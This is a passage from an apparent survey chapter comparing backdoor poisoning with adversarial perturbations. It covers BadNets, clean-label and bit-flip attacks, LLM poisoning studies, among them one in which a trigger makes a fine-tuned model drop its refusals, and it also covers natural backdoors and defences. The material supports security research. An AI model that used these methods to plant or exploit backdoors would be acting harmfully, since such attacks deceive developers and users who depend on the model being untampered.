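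*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* makes the same distinction and treats white-box and black-box as subdivisions of test-time attacks, which leave the model unchanged. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) sorts defences by a finer set of stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish backdoors from two simpler kinds of attack. Evasion attacks alter only test inputs. Training-only attacks alter training images so that the model misclassifies a particular, unaltered test image. Backdoor attacks alter both training and test inputs.

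The stage at which the attacker acts determines what a defender can still check. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) compare three situations in *Backdoor Learning*. A company that trains on somebody else's dataset can clean the data first. A company that rents a training platform can't see what the platform did with its data, but it can test and retrain the model it gets back. A company that uses somebody else's finished model through an online service can only filter the inputs. Checking the training data or the weights would not reveal a perturbation attack, because the attack changes neither.

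### BadNets

The BadNets experiments of 2017 are the standard example of an attack during a model's training. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who lacks the hardware to train a large network. The user chooses the architecture, and an outside trainer trains the model and returns the weights. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they test the model on labelled examples the trainer never sees and accept it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold $a^*$. The threshold may come from a contract, knowledge of the task, or a simpler model trained in-house.

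A malicious trainer has to meet two conditions. Write $w_\varepsilon$ for the weights the trainer returns, $w_0$ for the weights of an honestly trained model, and $l(x)$ for the label the attacker wants:

$$\text{accuracy of } f_{w_\varepsilon} \text{ on the user's examples} \;\geq\; a^*$$

$$f_{w_\varepsilon}(x) = l(x) \neq f_{w_0}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that contains the trigger}$$

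The second condition is stricter than the definition by Wu and colleagues given earlier, because it also depends on how an honestly trained model behaves. A sticker that would make such a model misread a stop sign in the same way does not count as a trigger here, even if it is useful to an attacker.

The trainer may add training examples, change the learning rate or even set weights by hand, but can't change the architecture without the user noticing. The same network therefore has to do its ordinary job and recognise the trigger. Gu and colleagues added triggered and relabelled copies of randomly chosen training images to the training set. In some runs the training error did not converge until they changed the learning rate or the batch size, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do.

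The first experiment used handwritten digits and a network that was 99.5% accurate when trained without a backdoor. It tested all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in every case at least 99.91% of triggered images received the attacker's label. In a harder version, the trigger had to make the network label each digit as the next one, so the network still had to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

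The traffic sign experiment used 8,612 images of US roads and a network that finds signs in a photograph and sorts them into stop, speed limit and warning signs. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note, placed on the signs. The attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
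|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The paper's introduction describes the loss of clean accuracy as less than 1%. That is right for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered average accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The loss was larger for speed limit signs. The network with the bomb trigger recognised 76.3% of clean speed limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, so a user who checked each class separately might have rejected the backdoored network.

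In another variant, the yellow square was meant to make the network give any wrong label. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for a network without the backdoor. The square alone therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, perhaps by covering part of the sign, but the backdoor causes most of the drop. The attack also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the backdoored network labelled their photograph a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

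They then tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining for a new task. A user downloads the backdoored US network, keeps the layers that extract shapes and edges, and retrains the remaining layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network built the same way from a US network without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. Because the attacker doesn't know the new labels, they can cause errors but can't choose which ones.

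The paper's headline figure of a 25% loss comes from a strengthened version of the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the US network that activated only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20. The Swedish network's accuracy with the trigger then fell to 45.1%, about 25 percentage points below the honest network's. Its accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, so strengthening the backdoor makes the network more likely to fail the user's check.

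An attacker can also interfere after training, while a model is in storage or on its way to the user. The Caffe Model Zoo was then the most popular collection of ready-made networks. Gu and colleagues found a model there whose published checksum, a short code computed from a file to reveal changes, did not match the file. None of the model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that someone had forgotten to update the checksum, but a model replaced by an attacker would have looked the same to users.

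Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models", while their own attack introduces a backdoor. They contrast it with work by Evtimov and colleagues, who designed stickers that made an honestly trained network misread stop signs. The stickers' patterns had to exploit weaknesses the network already had, whereas a trainer who plants a backdoor can choose an ordinary Post-it note and train the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues therefore expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody found a way to prevent adversarial examples. A backdoor needs no malfunction, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat it accordingly.

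### The poisoned training objective

Poisoning works without any change to the training program. Let $C$ be the set of clean examples and $P$ the set of images the attacker uses for poisoning, with $N$ examples in total. Write $G(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added and $t$ for the target class. Training on the mixture means solving

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in C} L(f_w(x_i),\, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{x_j\in P} L(f_w(G(x_j)),\, t)\Big]$$

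The sum over $C$ is small when the model does its ordinary job well, and the sum over $P$ is small when the model outputs the target class for images with the trigger. The developer intends only the first, but the program lowers the total, so it trains the model to do both.

Li and colleagues put this into a general form that covers many poisoning attacks:

$$\min_{w,\,G} \; R_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{visible}}$$

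$R_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on clean examples, $R_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the average loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label, and $R_{\text{visible}}$ measures how easily a person or program could spot the poisoned images. In BadNets, the attacker fixes the trigger in advance and ignores visibility, so $\lambda_2 = 0$. Dividing the earlier objective by the share of clean examples, $|C|/N$, then gives the same formula with $\lambda_1 = |P|/|C|$.

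The number of poisoned examples therefore determines how much weight training gives to the backdoor. For the 57 pictures that Chen and colleagues added to about 600,000, $\lambda_1$ is about 0.0001. This can be enough if the clean examples do not counteract the backdoor, as with the corner pixel in the road-sign illustration.

### Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

In a dirty-label attack, the plain form of poisoning, the images in $P$ come from other classes and get false labels. In a clean-label attack, the images already belong to class $t$, so a person checking the training set finds no false labels. The objective is the same in both. Clean-label attacks also suit attackers who cannot control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a scanning service but antivirus software assigns its label.

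The model can get these images right without using the trigger, so training on them strengthens the trigger's effect less. In the road-sign classifier, each poisoned picture labelled "not stop" pushes the corner weight down with a strength of $\sigma(-ys)$, the factor in the gradient formula that grows with the model's error. Suppose the classifier gives clear stop signs a score of $+5$ and other pictures a score of $-5$. A stop sign falsely labelled "not stop" then pushes with a strength of $\sigma(5) = 0.993$, while a correctly labelled picture of something else pushes with a strength of $\sigma(-5) = 0.0067$, about 150 times less.

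Goldblum and colleagues describe how Turner and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by using adversarial perturbations. Before adding the trigger, the attacker perturbs each image of the target class so that a model would assign it to another class. The label still looks correct to a person. The perturbation makes the label harder to learn from the image's ordinary content, so the model trained on these images relies more on the trigger. In the road-sign example, a perturbation that moved the score of a "not stop" picture from $-5$ to $+1$ would raise the strength of the push from 0.0067 to $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

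Turner and colleagues' attack combines a backdoor with adversarial perturbations. The attacker computes the perturbations with a method such as projected gradient descent, but puts the perturbed examples into the training set instead of feeding them to a finished model. Once the model is in use, the trigger alone can activate the backdoor. An attacker can therefore use the same computation to attack either the training data or a finished model.

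Other clean-label attacks keep the trigger out of the training data. In the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, also described by Goldblum and colleagues, the attacker adjusts images of the target class until a network's internal values for them are close to its values for images with the trigger. Even a defender who knew what the trigger looked like could not find it by searching the training set. Wallace and colleagues (2020) did something similar for text, using poisoned sentences that contain none of the trigger's words.

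An attacker can also do without a search. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed pattern that makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so this pattern differs from natural variation even when it is faint. The paper derives the pattern from a simple mathematical model of natural images, without training a substitute model or looking at the training data. The attacker still needs images of the target class to add the pattern to.

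### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Gu and colleagues reported that their digit attack worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set. Later attacks needed far fewer poisoned images. Yang and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 95.72% by poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 (0.04%), changing each colour value by at most 10/255.

Percentages of a whole training set can mislead, however, because the poisoned images may all come from one class. On IN-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 images and achieved a success rate of over 83%. Those images made up 0.4% of the training set, but they all came from the target class. If the classes are of equal size, the attacker had to alter about 40% of the images in that class.

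Language models learn from up to trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so poisoning even 0.1% of the training set would take a great deal of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough regardless of the training set's size. Their study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

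The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the standard amount. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

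Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with increases above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

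A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. These effects may roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

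The finding has limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one might need more documents. The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the study makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

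*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted during the initial training of models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights survived three kinds of later training on clean data. The poisoned models matched unpoisoned ones on benchmarks, and without the trigger they produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples. But poison made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the share used for Souly and colleagues' largest model. It is still unknown whether a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor that lasts.

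An attacker might be able to poison even 0.1% of a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set.

### Backdoors planted without the training data

The NIST observation that only backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data fits all these poisoning attacks, but it does not fit every backdoor. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Rakin and colleagues that planted a backdoor in a finished CIFAR-10 classifier by flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million that stored its weights in a computer's memory. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* explains how this could happen on a shared server, where one user's program can exploit a hardware fault called rowhammer to flip bits in memory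 that belongs to another user. Inspecting the model before deployment wouldn't help, because the model would still be clean at that point.

*Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) applies the idea of an adversarial perturbation to a model's weights. The attacker starts with a trained model and searches for small weight changes that plant a backdoor. The search uses examples with the trigger, which the attacker can supply without touching the developer's training set. The changes can be small enough to pass for rounding errors from moving a model to hardware with a different numerical precision.

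Vassilev and colleagues also list other ways to insert a backdoor. An attacker can alter the training algorithm's code or the network's structure. In federated learning, where many devices train one model together, a compromised device can send in harmful weight updates. The paper's remark about training and test data directly follows a description of backdoor poisoning. It is correct for that method but too narrow to define backdoors in general.

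The attacker does not always need to control test data either. Li and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, in which the trigger is something that already occurs in ordinary images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to give the attacker's label to green cars or to cars with racing stripes. Any photo of a green car activates the backdoor, whether or not the attacker supplied it. This is close to a training-only attack, except that it affects every image with a certain feature instead of one chosen image.

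In all these cases, somebody has changed the model so that it responds to the trigger, but not always before deployment. The bit-flipping attack takes place while the model is in use. The best-known real cases of data poisoning also happened after deployment, though they weren't backdoor attacks. Vassilev and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, which attackers poisoned through the new data these systems kept learning from. Conversely, an attacker using a transfer attack may finish computing the perturbation on a substitute model before the developer has trained the target.

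Whether the attacker changed the model is therefore a better test than when they acted. Timing is still a useful approximation because most attackers who can alter a model get the opportunity before it goes into use.

### Further differences in the surveys

According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, an attacker usually crafts an adversarial perturbation for one input, whereas the same backdoor trigger works on any input. Goldblum and colleagues add that one trigger can work on different models trained on the poisoned data. But universal perturbations fool an unaltered model on most inputs. Some backdoors use a different trigger for each image, and others work only on images from certain classes, so triggers are typically but not always reusable.

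Li and colleagues also point to the work left to do at the time of the attack. A perturbation attacker has to compute gradients or send queries for each new input, which can take too long for a real-time attack, while a backdoor attacker already has the trigger. But the fast gradient sign method takes only one backward pass, an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, and backdoors with a separate trigger for each image need some computation during the attack. The difference is in computation and convenience, though it can matter a lot to an attacker who has to fool a camera on a moving car.

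The freedom to choose the pattern is more fundamental, as two attacks on face recognition show. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by Sharif and colleagues on a system that had not been tampered with. The attacker prints a pattern on the frames of a pair of glasses to pass as another person, and has to compute that pattern to suit the system. Chen and colleagues' attacker instead picked a pair of purple sunglasses and used poisoned pictures to train the system to respond to them.

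Backdoor attackers do not always use this freedom. Li and colleagues say backdoor attacks differ from adversarial attacks in that the attacker knows the trigger without any optimisation, but their survey also includes a category of attacks with optimised triggers. Those attackers accept a less convenient pattern in return for a backdoor that works better. Some patterns are also harder to teach a model than others, as Chen and colleagues found with their faintly blended glasses. Still, only a backdoor attacker can change the model to suit a pattern.

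Li and colleagues also argue that the attacks work for different reasons. In their view, adversarial perturbations work because models and people respond to different things in an image, while backdoors work because neural networks have enough capacity to learn an extra link between a trigger and a label.

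## The case that both exploit features the model has learned

Li and colleagues explain the two attacks by different mechanisms, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe a shared one. In their view, both attackers add a feature to the input that the model treats as evidence for a class. An attacker making an adversarial perturbation finds such a feature by analysing the model, while one planting a backdoor introduces it during training.

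In the road-sign classifier, slightly changing a hundred pixels and lighting the corner pixel both lower the same score. That score is a weighted sum, and the classifier computes it the same way whether a weight was learned from clean or poisoned pictures.

The comparison is closest when a single pattern fools an unaltered model on many images, as a typical trigger does with a backdoored one.

### Universal perturbations

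Outside linear models like the road-sign classifier, there is no obvious reason why a pattern that works on one photograph should work on another. Yet Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found patterns that fooled six well-known image classifiers on most photographs. Write $c(x)$ for the class the model gives to image $x$. They looked for a single change $v$ that meets two conditions:

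$$\max_i |v_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \Pr_x\big[\,c(x+v) \neq c(x)\,\big] \ge r$$

No colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, and the model's answer must change for at least a share $r$ of all images.

The program builds $v$ from a collection of images. For each image, it checks whether the current $v$ already changes the model's answer. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the boundary, adds it to $v$, and trims any value that now exceeds $\varepsilon$. It goes through the collection several times until $v$ fools the model often enough.

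Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for each of six networks using 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each pattern could change a colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. When they tested the patterns on 50,000 other photographs, the network's answer changed for 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's answer on more than 30% of new images. The patterns also worked on networks they weren't computed for. The one for VGG-19 changed the other five networks' answers on 53.6% to 73.5% of images.

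These success rates count any change of answer, not only a change to a chosen class. But when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mapped how GoogLeNet classified the altered images, most fell into a few "dominant" classes. The added pattern behaved like a trigger, except that the attacker had not chosen the target classes.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch adds the choice of class. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be faint and replaced a small region of the image completely. Write $A(p,x)$ for image $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted on at a random place, size and angle, and $t$ for the target class. The attacker looks for the patch that gives the lowest average loss over many images and placements. The backdoor part of the poisoning objective from the previous section has the same form:

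$$\text{patch:}\;\; \min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_w(A(p,x)),\,t)\big] \qquad\quad \text{backdoor:}\;\; \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_w(A(p,x)),\,t)\big]$$

The patch attacker changes the pattern to suit a trained model whose weights stay fixed. The poisoner chooses the pattern first, and training on the poisoned data then adjusts the weights to respond to it. That training must also keep the loss on clean examples low, a constraint the patch attacker can ignore because the model already works. In both attacks, the pattern and the weights together produce class $t$.

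Brown and colleagues computed a patch for the class "toaster", printed it and put it on a table beside a banana. An image classifier labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added, and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. In tests on 400 images at each patch size, the patch was far more effective than a picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues think this is because each training photograph has only one correct label, even if it shows several things, so the classifier has to learn which object stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object.

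Someone could publish such a patch, and others could print and use it without knowing anything about the model. But the patch had to fill a large part of the picture to work against a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not used in computing the patch.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that ordinary backdoors are "weaker versions" of universal perturbations, since they have the same effect but also require the attacker to change the model. However, they point out that changing the model can allow a smaller trigger or add a hidden task. They planted a backdoor in an ImageNet model with a single pixel as the trigger, much smaller than any patch. They also made a face-counting model secretly recognise particular people when a trigger was present. Other researchers have used adversarial perturbations to make a model do a different task, but the perturbation covered almost 90% of the image.

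### Adversarial examples as features of the data

If patches and universal perturbations act like triggers, a model trained without tampering must have learned to respond to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it learned this from ordinary training data. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it.

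They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst change in the permitted set $\Delta$:

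$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

The shape of a dog's ears is typically robust to small changes. A faint texture common in pictures of dogs may be useful but not robust, because an attacker can add it to a picture of a cat.

A backdoor trigger also fits these definitions once the training data are poisoned. In the road-sign example, the corner pixel is always dark in clean pictures, so it cannot correlate with anything. Suppose 1% of the training pictures are poisoned, with the corner lit and the label "not stop", and half of the remaining pictures show stop signs. The correlation between a lit corner and the label "not stop" is then $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 0.1. The pixel is now a useful feature, but it is not robust against an attacker who can light it.

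In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether clean data contain such features. For each training image, such as a dog, they picked another class at random, such as "cat". They then computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier classify the image as "cat", and stored the perturbed image with that label. To a person, the labels in the resulting training set look random. They trained a new classifier on this set in the usual way and tested it on normal, correctly labeled images.

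The new classifier recognised ordinary test images with good accuracy. It had never seen an unaltered picture of a cat labelled "cat", so it must have learned about cats from the perturbations. In a harder version, the label depended on the true class, so that every dog, for instance, got the label of the next class on the list. A classifier that relied on the visible animal would have learned to give the wrong answer every time. Accuracy was still well above chance. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) confirmed this when they repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

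The procedure resembles dirty-label poisoning, with a perturbation in place of the trigger. If the experimenters had added a yellow square instead, the classifier would have learned to label images with the square as cats, but nothing about cats themselves. Because it did learn about cats, the perturbations must share some feature with ordinary pictures of cats, whereas a planted trigger need not have anything in common with its target class.

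Learned features also help explain transfer attacks. If separately trained models learn similar features from similar data, a perturbation that adds one of those features will fool several of the models.

### Adversarial examples that are bugs

The main objection is that some adversarial examples do not use features of the data at all. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed such examples. A classifier trained on them with their wrong labels does not learn to recognise ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues respond that useful but fragile features are enough to make models vulnerable, even if there are other causes.

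Crawford and colleagues call these examples "adversarial bugs" and describe them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. To find them, they trained four more copies of the attacked model, changing only the random starting weights. They took a perturbation to involve features of the data if it also changed the copies' outputs substantially, and counted it as a bug if it had little effect on them.

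After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, adversarial examples made with ordinary projected gradient descent still received the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer to copies of the model kept that label only 3.9% of the time, and the model returned to the correct answer for 85.7%. An ordinary trigger on a road sign has to survive changes in the camera's position, so it has more in common with the transferable examples.

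With very small perturbations, a sizeable share of successful examples were bugs, while larger perturbations mostly changed features. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the two kinds lie on a continuum. Their test assumes that separately trained copies learn much the same features, which may not be true for every architecture. Still, the feature explanation seems to fit universal perturbations, which often work across networks, better than it fits the faintest perturbations of single images.

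Other critics question what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just sort images into the classes from which the experimenters extracted them.

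### Triggers as features of the data

Ilyas and colleagues explain adversarial perturbations in terms of features the model has learned, and in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) take a similar position on backdoors. Many defences look for poisoned examples as outliers in the training set, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a feature already in the data.

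They support this with examples, not a formal proof. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The resulting model tended to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when a hat was added. Hats already occur in ImageNet, though rarely, and a cat in a hat labelled "cat" is a plausible training example, so a defence would need some basis for removing it.

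In another example, they left the training data unchanged and added a tennis ball to pictures of other things. An ordinary ImageNet model answered "tennis ball", so an attacker could use the ball exactly like a trigger. That answer is arguably partly right, since the picture now contains a tennis ball. The researchers' other example, taken from earlier work by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem. Adding antlers to pictures from other CIFAR-10 classes makes models more likely to answer "deer", even though the correct answer, such as "frog", has not changed.

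Every defence therefore has to make an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues give several examples. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal values, but attackers can design poison that blends in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but a hat used as a trigger can be large. Another approach assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help the model with clean ones, but the correctly labelled pictures in a clean-label attack can help.

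Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly $k$ other examples with that feature are in the training set. The output here measures how clearly the model prefers the label given in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

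A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few more pictures of it greatly improve the model's answers on that breed, whereas blue sky is a weak feature. For a successful backdoor with $p$ poisoned examples, $g(0)$ is low and $g(p)$ is high, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first.

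To estimate strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. They used these networks to work out roughly how much each training example affects the model's answer on every other one. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly support one another, removed the 10% that appeared most often in such groups, and trained a new model on the rest.

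The researchers tested eight attacks, four of them clean-label. Before the defence, the models correctly classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of images with the trigger. Afterwards they classified between 83.1% and 85.1% correctly, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The assumption failed at first in one case, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Half the training set already contained so many triggers that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. They solved this by training on random subsets of 30% instead, and removed 20% of the examples.

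The method finds strong features whether or not somebody planted them, so on a clean dataset it would remove the examples that contain the strongest natural feature. An attacker who accepts a less reliable trigger might also avoid detection by keeping the trigger weaker than some natural feature.

### Natural backdoors in ordinary models

The tennis ball is a natural backdoor, a trigger-like pattern that works on a model nobody has tampered with. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how common such patterns are. They downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer programs. They searched each model for the kinds of patterns used as triggers in 20 published backdoor attacks. For the image classifiers, a pattern counted only if it was no larger than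 the trigger in the corresponding attack, by a measure suited to that kind of pattern.

They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing programs for detecting planted backdoors found at most 65. On a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of test reviews. On an ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign 93.82% of 50,000 images to one class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%, but its designer may not have tried to make it as small as possible.

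Success varied greatly with the kind of pattern. For the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the averages for triggers meant to work on images of every class include the following:

| Kind of trigger | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced with part of another picture | 99.95% |
| Faint change over the whole image | 95.53% |
| Small patch | 88.31% |
| Colour filter, as in a photo app | 67.99% |
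| Pattern and position computed separately for each image | 57.73% |
| Slight warping of the image | 31.50% |

The highest figure is the least surprising, since replacing half of a picture may well change what it shows. The low figure for warping means some planted triggers have no good natural equivalent. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors of this type do not occur in practice.

Their explanation for natural backdoors agrees with that of Ilyas and colleagues. They computed patterns that worked on three models and tried them on five others with different architectures but the same training data. Most still succeeded more than 70% of the time, although a pattern based on image style succeeded only about half the time on three of the models. Changing the training settings had a smaller effect. Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the dataset, from which different models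 learn similar shortcuts.

Tao and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from universal perturbations, which are faint, alter pixel values directly and don't target a chosen class. A natural backdoor can be a visible patch or a change of style, and it causes the model to predict a particular class. This makes it closer to an adversarial patch, and a natural backdoor that consists of a single patch hardly differs from one.

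They also tested five ImageNet models that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Each model was trained with perturbations of a different size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For models trained with small perturbations, the search still found patches within the size limit that worked more than 70% of the time. For the model trained with the largest perturbations, of size 5.0, the search needed a patch above the limit. But that model classified only 56.13% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary model.

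The results were less regular for patterns based on image style. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time against a model trained with perturbations of size 1.0, but 60% of the time against one trained with size 3.0. Training against stronger perturbations did not always give better protection against natural backdoors. This may be because adversarial training teaches a model to resist a particular set of changes, and a patch or a change of style can lie far outside it.

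### Natural backdoors in code models

The evidence is more mixed for code models. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for variable and function names that would act as triggers in normally trained models. They tested 44 combinations of model, task and target, and describe natural backdoors as prevalent.

The success rates are not always high enough to justify so strong a word. In detecting security flaws in code, the best triggers worked 68% of the time on average for the model UniXcoder, but only about 6% for CodeT5. In summarizing code, the averages were 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder, both in small versions with just over a billion weights. Planted triggers in the flaw-detection models worked almost every time.

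The study gives unusually direct evidence about the cause. For code search and code summaries, Chen, Sun and colleagues checked which words occurred disproportionately often with the target in the training data. Every trigger they examined contained at least one such word. One trigger, a long name that included "filename", moved the relevant code up the search results to an average of 31% of the way down the list. Without "filename", the average was 41%. Removing other words generally made little difference. But the words most strongly associated with the target did not work well by themselves, so the model was responding to combinations of words that the search program had found.

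The word "natural" is somewhat debatable. Chen, Sun and colleagues say that natural backdoors come from meaningful patterns in the data, while an attacker constructs universal perturbations by optimisation. But they also used optimisation to find their triggers, and some of the names they found look nothing like ordinary code. They reply that the search reveals shortcuts the model had already learned. Ilyas and colleagues say much the same about adversarial perturbations.

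Chen, Sun and colleagues compared the internal values of CodeBERT on code with and without a trigger. In the last of the model's twelve layers, a planted trigger moved these values by an average distance of 7.82, and the affected examples formed a separate cluster. Natural triggers moved them by only 2.82, and the examples remained mixed with clean ones. Both kinds of trigger served as evidence for a class, but the models seem to have processed that evidence differently. This comparison covers only one architecture and one task, and an attacker can try to make a planted trigger blend in better.

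### Cause, responsibility and remedy

Even if a model responds to a planted trigger exactly as it responds to a natural one, only the planted trigger depends on an attacker. If the model is retrained without the poisoned images, a yellow Post-it note no longer makes it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A natural trigger such as a tennis ball still works after retraining because no attacker created it. Khaddaj and colleagues rely on this difference when they assume that $g(0)$, the model's response to the trigger when trained without poisoned examples, is low for a backdoor. If it were high, they would consider the model compromised before the attack began.

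A shared mechanism does not settle who is responsible. Two collections of photographs could contain exactly the same images, including many of cats wearing hats. In one, the owners dressed up their cats, and in the other, an attacker pasted the hats on. The same training run would produce the same model from both. An investigator could not tell the cases apart from the pictures or the weights, and would have to find out who assembled the collection and why. That history matters a great deal to a client who paid for a model that had not been tampered with.

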